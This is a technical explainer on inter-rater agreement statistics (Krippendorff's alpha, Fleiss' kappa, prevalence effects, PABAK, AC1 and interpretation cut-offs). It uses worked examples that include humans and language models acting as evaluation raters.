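Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers and 12 items. The pooled ratings contain nine 1s, thirteen 2s, ten 3s, five 4s and three 5s. The ordinal distance between 1 and 2 is (22 − 11)² = 121, and the distance between 4 and 5 is (8 − 4)² = 16. Confusing 1 with 2 therefore counts more than seven times as much as confusing 4 with 5, because there are more 1s and 2s than 4s and 5s. Alpha for these data is 0.743 with nominal distances, 0.815 with ordinal ones and 0.849 with interval ones.

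Ordinal distances don't assume that all steps on the scale are equal, but they make the penalty for a disagreement depend on the data. Penalties can differ between two studies that use the same rubric, and adding or removing a rater also changes them.

Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing. In Krippendorff's example, 7 of the 48 possible ratings are absent, and one item has only a single rating, which is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with. For every other item, the method compares each rating with all the others and divides each comparison by the item's number of ratings minus one. An item with four ratings therefore has twice the weight of an item with two, and each rating has equal influence.

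The last difference is small. Fleiss' Pe is the chance that two ratings drawn from the pool match if you put the first one back before drawing the second. Alpha's expected disagreement is calculated without putting the first one back.

### Which coefficient suits which study

| | Average pairwise kappa | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raters** | The same ones throughout | Can change from item to item, but every item needs the same number | Can change, in any number |
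| **Missing ratings** | Each pair uses the items both rated | Not allowed | Allowed |
| **Ordered scale** | Weighted kappa for each pair | No partial credit | Ordinal or interval distances |

Moss chooses between coefficients mainly by whether the raters are fixed or interchangeable. Conger's kappa suits a study in which the same four pathologists rate every biopsy. When each item goes to whichever crowdworkers are free, there are no fixed pairs of raters to compare, so Fleiss' kappa or alpha is the natural choice. The choice matters little when the raters have similar rating distributions. In a set of 50 breast cancer biopsies that Moss reanalysed, the two kinds of coefficient were almost identical.

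The raters in an evaluation group are usually fixed, because specific people and models all rate the same items. They are also not interchangeable, since the goal is often to learn whether the models rate like the people. The average of pairwise kappas is therefore the better default, supplemented by alpha if many ratings are missing.

The limits in the middle column apply to Fleiss' original formula. *TripleGrader* (2026), a web platform on which several people grade items from 0 to 10, extends the formula to quadratic weights and to items with different numbers of raters. Each item contributes its average disagreement, so an item with two grades counts as much as one with five, whereas alpha would give it less weight.

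The choice can change the result considerably. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three people scored a university chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 on two criteria. One was groundedness, which means that the university's documents support the answer.

| | Groundedness (39 answers) | Correctness (43 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Average pairwise kappa, linear weights | 0.87 | 0.60 |
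| Alpha, ordinal distances | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The gap is wider for correctness because the raters often split between neighbouring scores of 1 and 2, which Fleiss' kappa counts as complete disagreement. Weighted kappa can be extended beyond two raters, as Moss's weighted version of Conger's kappa and the *TripleGrader* formula both show. Farinas and colleagues averaged the weighted kappas over pairs on the grounds that it could not, but the average is still a good choice.

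### When a paper reports both Fleiss' kappa and alpha

For yes/no ratings by R raters of N items, with none missing, Rao and Callison-Burch give an exact relation between the two:

alpha = kappa + (1 − kappa) / (NR)

In the ten-answer example, NR is 30 and alpha is 0.583 + 0.417 / 30 = 0.597. With three raters, 100 items and a kappa of 0.6, the difference is about 0.001, which disappears in rounding. A paper that reports both kappa and alpha for pass/fail ratings reports one result twice, so their match is not extra evidence that the raters are reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch advise picking one.

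The correction is noticeable only in tiny studies. In an example from Krippendorff, two observers make yes/no judgments of ten items. Alpha is 0.095 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.048, about half as much, but ten items are too few to draw conclusions from either. The example confirms that the divisor is the total number of ratings, here 20. Moss prints twice that number, which would give an alpha of 0.071.

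Moss's derivation shows that the relation holds for any scale, provided that both coefficients use the same distances and no ratings are missing. This makes it useful for checking published figures. If a paper reports clearly different values of Fleiss' kappa and alpha for complete pass/fail ratings, one of them is wrong. For correctness in the chatbot study, the formula accounts for only 0.004 of the 0.17 difference between the two coefficients, and the rest is due to the ordinal distances.

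### Splitting the pairs into three blocks

A group of people and models contains human–human, human–model and model–model pairs. Agreement in the human–human pairs is the baseline against which to compare agreement in the human–model pairs when judging a model rater. High agreement in the model–model pairs shows that the models rate alike, but they could all differ from the people in the same way.

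A single group figure mixes the blocks in proportion to their numbers of pairs, and the model–model block grows quickly. Suppose that three people work with either three or twelve models, and that the average kappa within each block stays the same:

| Block | Average kappa | Pairs with 3 models | Pairs with 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–human | 0.70 | 3 | 3 |
| Human–model | 0.35 | 9 | 36 |
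| Model–model | 0.85 | 3 | 66 |
| **Whole group** | | **0.52** | **0.67** |

Adding nine models raises the group's average kappa from 0.52 to 0.67, even though the models agree with the people no more than before. The human–model kappa is 0.35, half the human baseline, but neither average reveals this. Fleiss' kappa and alpha have the same weakness because they also combine all the pairs.

The remedy is to publish the full table of pairs, with people listed first and models second, and an average for each block. This takes no extra computation. The individual pairs are worth checking too, because a block's average can hide pairs that agree poorly. *Initial validation of the LSPain scale*, a study of a tool for assessing back pain in dogs, published a heat map of the 45 pairs among ten general observers. Their alpha was 0.81, but kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.63 to 0.98. The study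 also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.98 for these observers. That figure is for the average of all ten scores, which is much more stable than any one person's score, so it gives little idea of how well two observers agree.

Repeated runs of one model do not belong in the model–model block as separate raters, because they would mix each model's agreement with itself into the agreement between models. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* ran four candidate model raters three times each. Fleiss' kappa between runs was 0.76 for GPT-5, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers reduced each model's three runs to a majority vote before comparing it with people.

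They also took the majority vote of the five human experts, using the lowest score if the vote was tied, and found that the models agreed with this majority better than the experts agreed with one another. They point out that the comparison is lopsided, because a majority vote removes much of the noise in individual ratings. Suppose that five people each judge a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two of them agree on 68% of items. The majority of the five is right 94% of the time, so a model that is also 80% accurate agrees with it on 77% of items. The model appears to beat the human baseline by nine points, although it is only as accurate as each person. Averaging the model's agreement with each individual avoids this problem.

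### Ties, refusals and "cannot assess"

Raters do not always give a usable rating. A model may refuse or answer that it cannot assess the item, and a person choosing the better of two answers may call a tie. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on model raters and found that the treatment of such cases varied widely, and that papers almost never presented it as a deliberate choice. They use this table to show why it matters:

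| | Model: met | Model: not met | Model: cannot assess | Human's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: met** | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| **Human: not met** | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| **Human: cannot assess** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **Model's total** | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

The same 100 answers yield three different results:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Answers used | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
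| Drop the answer if either rater abstains | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Recode as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep as a third category | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Each kappa correctly measures a different quantity. Dropping abstentions measures how well the raters agree on answers that both judge. Those answers are probably easier, so this kappa is a poor guide to agreement on the whole set unless abstentions are unrelated to difficulty. A model can also raise this kappa by avoiding hard cases. A kappa of 0.7 is less impressive from a model that abstains on 40% of answers than from one that abstains on 5%, so the share of answers covered has to be reported with kappa.

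Recoding measures agreement on whether the raters found the criterion met, which suits a system that counts anything short of "met" as a failure. But it gives a model that expresses uncertainty the same score as one that confidently marks the answer "not met".

Keeping "cannot assess" as a third category means that agreement on when to abstain is measured too. A model and a person who both abstain may agree less than they appear to, because Rao and Callison-Burch note that models typically abstain when the answer lacks evidence, while people abstain when the criterion is ambiguous. Fleiss' kappa counts "met" against "cannot assess" as a full disagreement, whereas ordinal alpha counts it as a partial one if "cannot assess" is the middle category. The two statistics can therefore rank the same raters differently. A table of each model's verdicts lets readers apply their own weights to the disagreements.

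A technical refusal, unlike a considered "cannot assess", contains no opinion about the answer, so it is reasonable to treat the rating as missing. In the drug-discovery evaluation, a content filter blocked Claude Opus 4.7 on two of the 30 questions, probably because they involved drug analogues and chemical reactions. The researchers treated those two ratings as missing, so Claude's figures cover 28 questions while the other models' cover 30. Recomputing every model's figures on the shared 28 would make the comparison fair.

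Missing ratings leave fewer fully rated items as the group grows. If six raters each skip 10% of items independently, only 53% of the items have a full set of ratings. The original Fleiss' kappa would discard the other 47%, whereas alpha and pairwise kappas would use nearly all the ratings. No coefficient corrects for the reason ratings are missing, so if a model skips the difficult items, agreement will look better than it is.

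### Pooling criteria or averaging them

Most rubrics have several criteria, which can be combined by pooling or averaging. Pooling computes a single kappa from all the decisions on all the criteria. Averaging computes kappa for each criterion and takes the mean.

Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with two criteria. Answers meet criterion A 80% of the time, and kappa is 0.9. Answers meet criterion B only 5% of the time, and kappa is 0.2. The average of the two kappas is 0.55, while they put the pooled kappa near 0.85. If both raters have the same rates of "met", the pooled kappa is 0.89.

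The difference between the two criteria's rates better explains the high pooled kappa than the paper's claim that criterion A dominates, since each criterion supplies half the decisions. When the rates differ, raters can agree in a pooled list merely by knowing which criterion they are rating. Even if they agreed no better than chance on either criterion, their pooled kappa would be 0.58.

A third method avoids this. Moons and Vandervieren describe it for studies in which an item can belong to several categories at once, so that each category is a separate yes/no decision, like a criterion. It averages Po and Pe over the criteria and applies the kappa formula once, which gives 0.74 in the example, and 0 if the raters agree only by chance on both criteria. They cite simulations by De Vries and colleagues in which this value was almost always closer to the true kappa than the plain average.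 The method also gives a value when one criterion has no kappa because every answer met it. The name "pooled kappa" is used for this method too, so a paper that uses the term needs to specify what was pooled.

A pooled kappa can hide large differences in agreement between criteria. In the drug-discovery evaluation, Fleiss' kappa for the five experts was 0.54 when all four criteria were pooled, which on its own would suggest moderate agreement on everything. Calculated separately, kappa was 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevance, structural clarity and staying within scope. The average across the four criteria was about 0.3.

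The separate figures also help identify different remedies. On scope, one expert marked 1 of 30 answers "below target" and another marked 13, so the experts evidently read the rubric differently, and it needs rewriting. The selected model rater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was stricter than the human majority in all seven of its disagreements on completeness and more generous in all four on structural clarity. These opposite errors would partly cancel out in a pooled average score.

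Some teams combine the criteria into one overall verdict, for example by passing an answer only if it meets all of them, and then compute kappa on the verdicts. If the team will use that verdict, its kappa is the most relevant one. You can't calculate it from the other kappas, because it depends on how the criteria combine. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the pooled, averaged and per-item values for any rubric with more than a handful of criteria.

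A rater who misreads an answer can judge several criteria wrongly at once, so the rater's verdicts on that answer are not independent. A bootstrap that draws individual verdicts will therefore usually produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. Drawing whole items, with all their criteria and raters, keeps the related verdicts together.

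## Why skewed ratings can give high agreement and low kappa

Two raters can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa near 0. This happens when most ratings fall into one category, as they often do in evaluations, because a good chatbot passes most tests and few of its answers are dangerous. Suppose that three pairs of raters each mark 100 answers pass or fail, and that every pair agrees on 90 of them:

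| | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1** | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **Pair 2** | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| **Pair 3** | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

Kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Every pair disagrees on 10 answers. Independent raters with Pair 1's pass rates would disagree on 50 answers, so 10 is a large improvement on chance. They would disagree on only 18 with Pair 2's pass rates and on 9.5 with Pair 3's, which is slightly fewer than Pair 3's observed 10.

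The pairs also differ in how well their raters agree about failures. In Pair 2, each rater fails 10 answers, and both fail 5 of the same answers. In Pair 3, each rater fails 5 answers, but they have none in common. If the ratings are meant to find bad answers, Pair 3's 90% agreement is of little use.

### The same raters on different items

Pair 3 may be worse at rating than Pair 1, or it may just have had fewer bad answers to find. To see how much the items matter, suppose that two raters check answers for a fault and make independent mistakes. Each is right 90% of the time, whether or not the fault is there. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so their raw agreement is 0.82 however many answers have the fault. *Kappa and Rater Accuracy* generalizes this result. In its model, observed agreement depends only on the raters' accuracy and the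 number of categories.

Chance agreement (Pe) depends on the prevalence of the fault, the share of answers that have it. If 10% of answers are faulty, each rater reports a fault in 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18% of them. Pe is then 0.18² + 0.82² = 0.705, and kappa is 0.39.

| Answers with the fault | Raw agreement | Kappa | Reported faults that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 90% |
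| 25% | 0.82 | 0.57 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 32% |

Kappa falls by more than half between the first row and the last, although the raters' accuracy doesn't change. Most of the fall comes when prevalence is extreme. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, advise caution once a category's prevalence passes 60%, but for these two raters a prevalence of 60% lowers kappa only from 0.64 to 0.63.

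Raw agreement also changes with prevalence if raters are better at one category than the other. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, consider two raters who each catch 70% of positive cases and correctly clear 95% of negative ones. When prevalence drops from 50% to 10%, their raw agreement rises from 0.74 to 0.87, while their kappa falls from 0.45 to 0.37. A team comparing two such datasets could reach opposite conclusions about which ratings were better, depending on which statistic it used.

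Weighted kappa also depends on the items, as the example of the model that always scored one point lower showed. This is also true when the raters' errors are random. If each rater's errors have a variance of 0.5, quadratic kappa is 0.75 when the items' true quality has a variance of 1.5, but 0.33 when the items are more similar and that variance is 0.25.

### The two paradoxes

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990, in *High agreement but low kappa*. One is the effect above, in which skewed ratings produce a low kappa despite high agreement. The other is that, for a given level of raw agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters' distributions differ than when they are alike. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate it with two tables that both have 60% agreement:

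| | Both yes | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | Both no | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar raters** | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| **Different raters** | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The similar raters say yes to 60 and 70 items, and the different raters to 60 and 30. As *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* explains, raters with similar distributions usually have a higher chance agreement, so the same raw agreement gives them a lower kappa. Part of the difference in kappa here is because the second table is also more evenly split between yes and no. If we keep the similar raters' 45 and 15 agreements and change only their disagreements, from 15 and 25 to 35 and 5, kappa rises from 0.13 to 0.20.

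This paradox is less of a problem in practice because raw agreement seldom stays fixed. If one rater says yes to 60 of 100 items and the other to 30, they must disagree on at least 30, so when a model becomes more lenient than the human, both raw agreement and kappa will usually fall. The paradox matters when kappa rises but raw agreement doesn't, because the rise may only reflect a growing difference in how strict the raters are.

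Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) proposed two indices that measure these effects:

prevalence index (PI) = (both yes − both no) / number of items

bias index (BI) = (only A says yes − only B says yes) / number of items

"Bias" here means only that the raters use "yes" at different rates. The prevalence index is 0 for Pair 1, 0.80 for Pair 2 and 0.90 for Pair 3, and the bias index is 0 for all of them. For two categories, the indices determine chance agreement:

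Pe = (1 + PI² − BI²) / 2

Skew therefore raises chance agreement (Pe) and lowers kappa, while a difference in strictness between the raters does the reverse. For Pair 2, Pe is (1 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.82.

The formula also helps separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of differing distributions. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare Pair 2's table with one whose cells are 70, 10, 0 and 20, as another case of differing distributions raising kappa. Both tables have 90% agreement, and kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.74. But the prevalence index also drops, from 0.80 to 0.50. Splitting the ten disagreements evenly, so that the cells are 70, 5, 5 and 20, still gives a kappa of 0.73, so almost all of the rise comes from the change in prevalence.

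Despite its name, the prevalence index describes the ratings, not the items. Zec and colleagues point out that ratings can be skewed because one category is common among the items or because the raters lean towards it. If a human and a model both pass 95% of answers, the index is the same whether the answers are excellent or both raters are too lenient.

### Coefficients that stay high when ratings are skewed

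Byrt and colleagues also proposed the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which is what kappa would be if both indices were 0:

PABAK = 2Po − 1

Brennan and Prediger had proposed a more general coefficient in 1981. It sets chance agreement at 1/k for a scale with k categories, as if independent raters used every category equally often:

Brennan–Prediger = (Po − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With two categories, this is the same as PABAK.

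Kilem Gwet, a statistician, discussed the complaint that kappa is too sensitive to prevalence in *Inter-Rater Reliability* (2002). Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. If π is the share of all ratings that fall in a category, averaged over the raters, then:

AC1 chance agreement = sum of π(1 − π) over all categories / (k − 1)

AC1 is based on the idea that raters guess on only some of the items, and that heavily skewed ratings are a sign that they guessed on few. With two categories, the chance term is 2π(1 − π), which is at most 0.50 and shrinks towards 0 as the ratings become more skewed. For Pair 2, the chance term is 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88.

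| | Kappa | PABAK and Brennan–Prediger | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Pair 2** | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| **Pair 3** | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so reporting both 90% raw agreement and a PABAK of 0.80 gives the same result twice. Another weakness of the Brennan–Prediger coefficient is that unused categories raise it. With 90% agreement, it is 0.80 on a two-point scale, 0.85 on a three-point scale and 0.875 on a five-point scale, even if nobody uses the extra categories.

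AC1 also depends on prevalence. For the two raters who are right 90% of the time, it is 0.64 when 50% of answers have the fault, 0.74 when 10% do and 0.76 when 5% do. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, trace this to the chance term. Kappa compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent raters, whereas AC1 compares it with their expected disagreement. Independent raters with Pair 2's pass rates would agree on 82% of answers and disagree on 18%, so kappa uses 0.82 as its chance term and AC1 uses 0.18.

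Gwet also developed AC2, a weighted version of AC1 for ordinal scales. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a 2025 review, warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the verbal labels people attach to kappa, such as "substantial", do not apply to AC1.

### Is kappa wrong to fall?

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another coefficient, Bangdiwala's B, largely because it stays close to raw agreement when ratings are skewed. Zec and colleagues likewise call AC1's values plausible because they are in line with raw agreement. Closeness to raw agreement is a poor test of a coefficient, because by that test raw agreement would be the best choice and there would be no reason to correct for chance.

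The effect of prevalence on kappa is not negligible, since it lowers kappa for the two 90%-accurate raters from 0.64 to 0.25. Werner Vach defended kappa in a 2005 paper, *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*, which Chen, Faris and colleagues (2009) list in *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* as showing that the effect is negligible. A better defence is that kappa should fall, because the ratings become less informative.

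The last column of the earlier table supports this defence. When half of all answers are faulty, 90% of the faults a rater reports are real. When 5% are faulty, 32% of the reported faults are real, because most reports are mistakes about the many sound answers. Anyone who acts on the reports has good reason to trust them less when faults are rare.

Mistakes also distort later analysis more when a category is rare. Suppose faulty answers are on average 100 words longer than sound ones, and the raters' mistakes are unrelated to length. If half of all answers are faulty, the answers a rater reports as faulty will average 80 words longer than the rest. If 10% are faulty, the difference shrinks to 49 words. Thompson and Walter (1988) studied the same kind of distortion in epidemiology in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, relating kappa to how much classification errors weaken an odds ratio,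 a standard measure of the link between an exposure and a disease.

The defence holds for judging a set of ratings, but not for judging the raters. Two raters could have a kappa of 0.25 if each is right 90% of the time on items with a prevalence of 5%, or if each is right only 75% of the time on evenly split items. When nearly every item belongs to one category, the ratings give little information about how well the raters can tell the categories apart, so a low kappa is weak evidence that they are bad raters.

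AC1 has the opposite problem, because raters can score well on it without reading the answers. Suppose a human passes 95% of answers and a model passes all of them automatically. Raw agreement is 0.95, kappa is 0, PABAK is 0.90 and AC1 is 0.95. If two raters each pass a random 95% of answers without reading any, AC1 is still 0.90. An agreement study is supposed to provide evidence that the raters read the answers, and AC1 provides almost none when ratings are this skewed.

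The data that Zec and colleagues use to recommend AC1 illustrate the danger. Three evaluators judged whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. They chose "community" 4, 0 and 6 times. All three agreed on 48 trials, and the ten "community" ratings were spread over the other nine, so only one trial received that rating from more than one evaluator. Kappa is 0.04 and AC1 is 0.88. The evaluators could not agree on which trials had randomised communities, and a reader who saw only the AC1 would miss this.

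AC1 was 0.78 and kappa was 0.23 on a second question, the type of trial design. Zec and colleagues say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs.

Chen and colleagues found a similar failure of PABAK. They compared the diagnosis codes in 4,008 hospital discharge records with reviewers' readings of the same patients' charts. The charts showed obesity in 8.3% of patients, the codes in 1.9%, and both in 1.6%, so the coders missed more than four in five of the obese patients. Kappa was 0.28, but PABAK was 0.86, and AC1 would be 0.92 by the formula above. Chen and colleagues note that coding guidelines tell coders not to record obesity in many cases, so poor agreement was expected.

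Kappa is a better single coefficient than PABAK or AC1 when the rare category matters, as it usually does in safety evaluations. PABAK and AC1 provide little information beyond raw agreement, and because their scale resembles kappa's, readers can easily mistake high values for evidence that raters can tell the categories apart.

### Two cases from 2026

Two veterinary eye specialists carried out pre-breeding examinations on the same 60 dogs and decided, for each eye, whether an abnormality was severe enough to rule out breeding. Their ratings showed the paradox of high agreement and low kappa. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the results in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*.

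| | Both "breed" | Only first examiner "breed" | Only second examiner "breed" | Both "don't breed" | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left eyes** | 52 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.18 |
| **Left eyes, rebalanced** | 27 | 6 | 1 | 26 | 88% | 0.77 |
| **Right eyes** | 51 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 98% | 0.91 |

The middle row is a simulation. Kowalska and colleagues turned 25 of the agreements on "breed" into agreements on "don't breed" and left the seven disagreements alone, which raised kappa from 0.18 to 0.77. PABAK is 0.77 before and after the change.

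The simulation isolates the effect of prevalence on the formula, but it does not predict how these examiners would do on a balanced set of eyes. It assumes that they would agree on 26 severe cases, when in reality they agreed on only one of the eight left eyes that at least one of them ruled out. A real sample with more severe cases could easily have contained more disagreements too.

Kappa can be high even when ratings are skewed, as it is for the right eyes. Their prevalence index is 0.78, not far below the 0.85 for the left eyes, yet their kappa is 0.91 because the examiners agreed on six of the seven eyes that at least one of them ruled out. Nothing about the dogs obviously explains why kappa is so much lower for the left eyes, and the difference may be partly chance. If the first examiner had also ruled out one of the six disputed left eyes, kappa would have been 0.35 instead of 0.18.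 The 95% confidence interval for the left eyes is wide, from −0.02 to 0.38, because so few eyes determine the result.

The other case comes from *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models follow medical guidelines. A model wrote conversations between doctors and patients, and clinicians scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for whether it included the intended recommendation. Two groups of clinicians gave identical scores to 97.05% of the conversations, with a kappa of −0.01. On whether the conversation gave a suitable background for the recommendation, they gave identical scores to 86.6%, with a kappa of 0.29.

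Tan and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the imbalance in the scores, over 90% of which were 1s. This is correct, but the kappa of −0.01 also means that the two groups almost never marked down the same conversation. The scores are good evidence that most of the conversations were sound, but they provide no evidence that the clinicians could reliably identify the unsound ones, which would have been hard to test with so few in the sample.

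The same benchmark has an example with a model rater. It used a model to grade other models' responses on three tasks and compared its grades with those of people, leaving out responses to which the people gave 0.5. Raw agreement below comes from the proportions that Tan and colleagues publish for each combination of grades:

| Task | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the recommendation | 95% | 0.84 |
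| Naming the guideline | 95% | 0.62 |
| Following the recommendation | 86% | 0.70 |

The model rater agreed with people more often on whether a response named the guideline than on whether it followed the recommendation, but its kappa for naming the guideline was lower. Few responses named the guideline correctly, so most of the agreement was on obvious failures. The comparison is not entirely fair, because excluding scores of 0.5 removed over 40% of the responses for detecting and following the recommendation but only 3% for naming the guideline.

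### A gap that skew does not explain

Norman and colleagues found an average gap of 38.6 percentage points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. They describe MT-Bench's labels (first answer better, second answer better, or tie) as balanced, so the gap doesn't appear to be another case of the first paradox.

Chance agreement is lowest when raters use all categories equally often, as Pair 1 shows, so their explanation that balanced labels raise it is wrong.

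A more likely cause, suggested in the first section, is that Norman and colleagues leave ties out of raw agreement but include them in kappa. They don't say how their kappa treats ties, but their figures make it nearly certain that it includes them. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a raw agreement of 0.851 and a kappa of 0.484. If both figures covered only comparisons without ties, chance agreement would have to be 0.71. The model and the humans would then both have to prefer the answer in the same position about 82% of the time, which contradicts the description of the labels as balanced.

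Including ties removes the difficulty. Suppose humans call a tie in 19% of comparisons, the model never does, and both otherwise choose each position equally often. The model disagrees with the humans on every tie and agrees with them on 0.851 of the remaining comparisons, so its overall agreement is 0.851 × 0.81 = 0.69. Chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.81 = 0.405, and kappa is 0.48.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time when ties were counted and 85% of the time when they were not. Correcting for chance lowers the 66% to 0.49, assuming chance agreement of one third, and the 85% to 0.70, assuming chance agreement of one half.

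Newer models can also call ties too rarely. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie (which included cases where both answers were poor) in only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons. A model like this will disagree with people on nearly every comparison that people call a tie.

Norman and colleagues also report smaller gaps on two benchmarks without ties, about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, and again attribute the difference to how balanced the labels are. The rate of disagreement is a simpler explanation and fits better. With two equally common labels, the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the share of items on which the raters disagree. The models disagreed with the labels on an average of 21% of JudgeBench items and 9% of RewardBench items, which accounts for most of both gaps. The same calculation would give a gap of only 17 points on MT-Bench,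 and the treatment of ties can account for the rest of the reported gap.

A kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench therefore partly measures how well a model recognises ties, which matters if the evaluation will use them. If the evaluation will discard ties, a kappa of about 0.70 better summarises 85% agreement.

### Reducing the problem

Skew is easy to remove when raters compare two answers, because the labels only give the position of the better answer. The standard loader for RewardBench always puts the better response first. The correct label is then always "A", so chance agreement equals raw agreement and kappa is 0 for every model. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order for each item, and the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

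For pass/fail ratings and scores, the alternative is to include more items from the rare category. If 5% of answers are faulty, a random sample of 100 has only about five faulty ones, too few to tell whether raters recognise the fault. Researchers can add answers from a weaker chatbot or answers with planted faults.

Raising the share of faulty answers in the sample changes what kappa measures. The two raters who are right 90% of the time have a kappa of 0.39 when 10% of the answers are faulty, and 0.64 when half are. The higher figure is a better measure of their skill but a worse guide to their ratings in normal use, where half of the faults they report will still be false alarms.

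Kappa also depends on how researchers find the extra items. Chen and colleagues took all 336 patients whose discharge codes listed a heart attack and added 336 at random from the 3,672 whose codes did not. Kappa between codes and charts rose from 0.71 in the full set to 0.88 in this balanced sample. But the heart attacks that the coders missed were all among the 3,672 patients, and the sample left out most of those patients. The codes included 61% of the heart attacks in the charts in the full set, but appear to include 94% in the balanced sample.

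A team can make the same mistake by using a model's own verdicts to choose which answers people will check. If the team takes all the answers the model failed and an equal number the model passed, the sample will contain few of the bad answers the model missed. Selecting items by something other than the ratings under study is better. Otherwise, the team can weight the items back to their original proportions. Counting each of the 336 patients without a heart attack code about 11 times lowers kappa in the balanced sample to 0.69, close to the original 0.71.

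Reporting agreement separately for each category requires no new data. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested this in their follow-up paper in 1990:

agreement on "pass" = 2 × both pass / (2 × both pass + disagreements)

agreement on "fail" = 2 × both fail / (2 × both fail + disagreements)

Pair 1 has 90% agreement on both passes and fails. Pair 2 has 94% agreement on passes and 50% on fails, and Pair 3 has 95% and 0%. Kowalska and colleagues report 94% agreement on left eyes suitable for breeding and 22% on those that were not. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* argues that these percentages are the most informative summary of a two-by-two table for clinicians. They are also easy to explain. If one rater in Pair 2 fails an answer, there is a 50% chance that the other fails it too.

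These percentages do not correct for chance, so they need to appear with the share of ratings in each category. Independent raters who each fail 10% of answers would have 10% agreement on fails. Pair 2's 50% is 44% of the way from that 10% to perfect agreement, matching its kappa of 0.44. When two raters have the same distribution of ratings, kappa always equals this fraction, whichever category you use.

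A study should publish the full table of ratings next to whatever coefficient it reports, as Chen and colleagues recommend. For pass/fail ratings, the table has only four counts, which are enough to calculate every pass/fail statistic in this section. A scale of 1 to 5 needs 25 counts. A group of raters needs one table for each pair, and these fit easily in an appendix or data file. Publishing the individual ratings is even better, because readers can then also calculate confidence intervals and check what happens when they leave out ties.

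## Reading a value against the 0.40 and 0.75 cut-offs

Papers that report kappa usually describe it with a word such as "moderate" or "excellent", taken from one of a handful of published scales. On one of the most common scales, agreement is poor below 0.40 and excellent above 0.75.

### Where the lines come from

The best-known scale appears in Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. It has six bands: poor (below 0), slight (0 to 0.20), fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect (0.81 to 1).

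The paper is mostly about methods for testing hypotheses. It covers the bands in a few lines, with no data or argument for where the boundaries fall. Landis and Koch call the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists sorted the records of 218 patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none.

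Later writers dropped that restriction. El Emam's *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (1998) and AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a chapter from Gwet's handbook on agreement, both say that Landis and Koch recommended the bands as a useful guideline, which is a stronger endorsement than the original paper gives. Banerjee and colleagues write that the literature has come to treat the suggestions as standards even though Landis and Koch admitted they were arbitrary.

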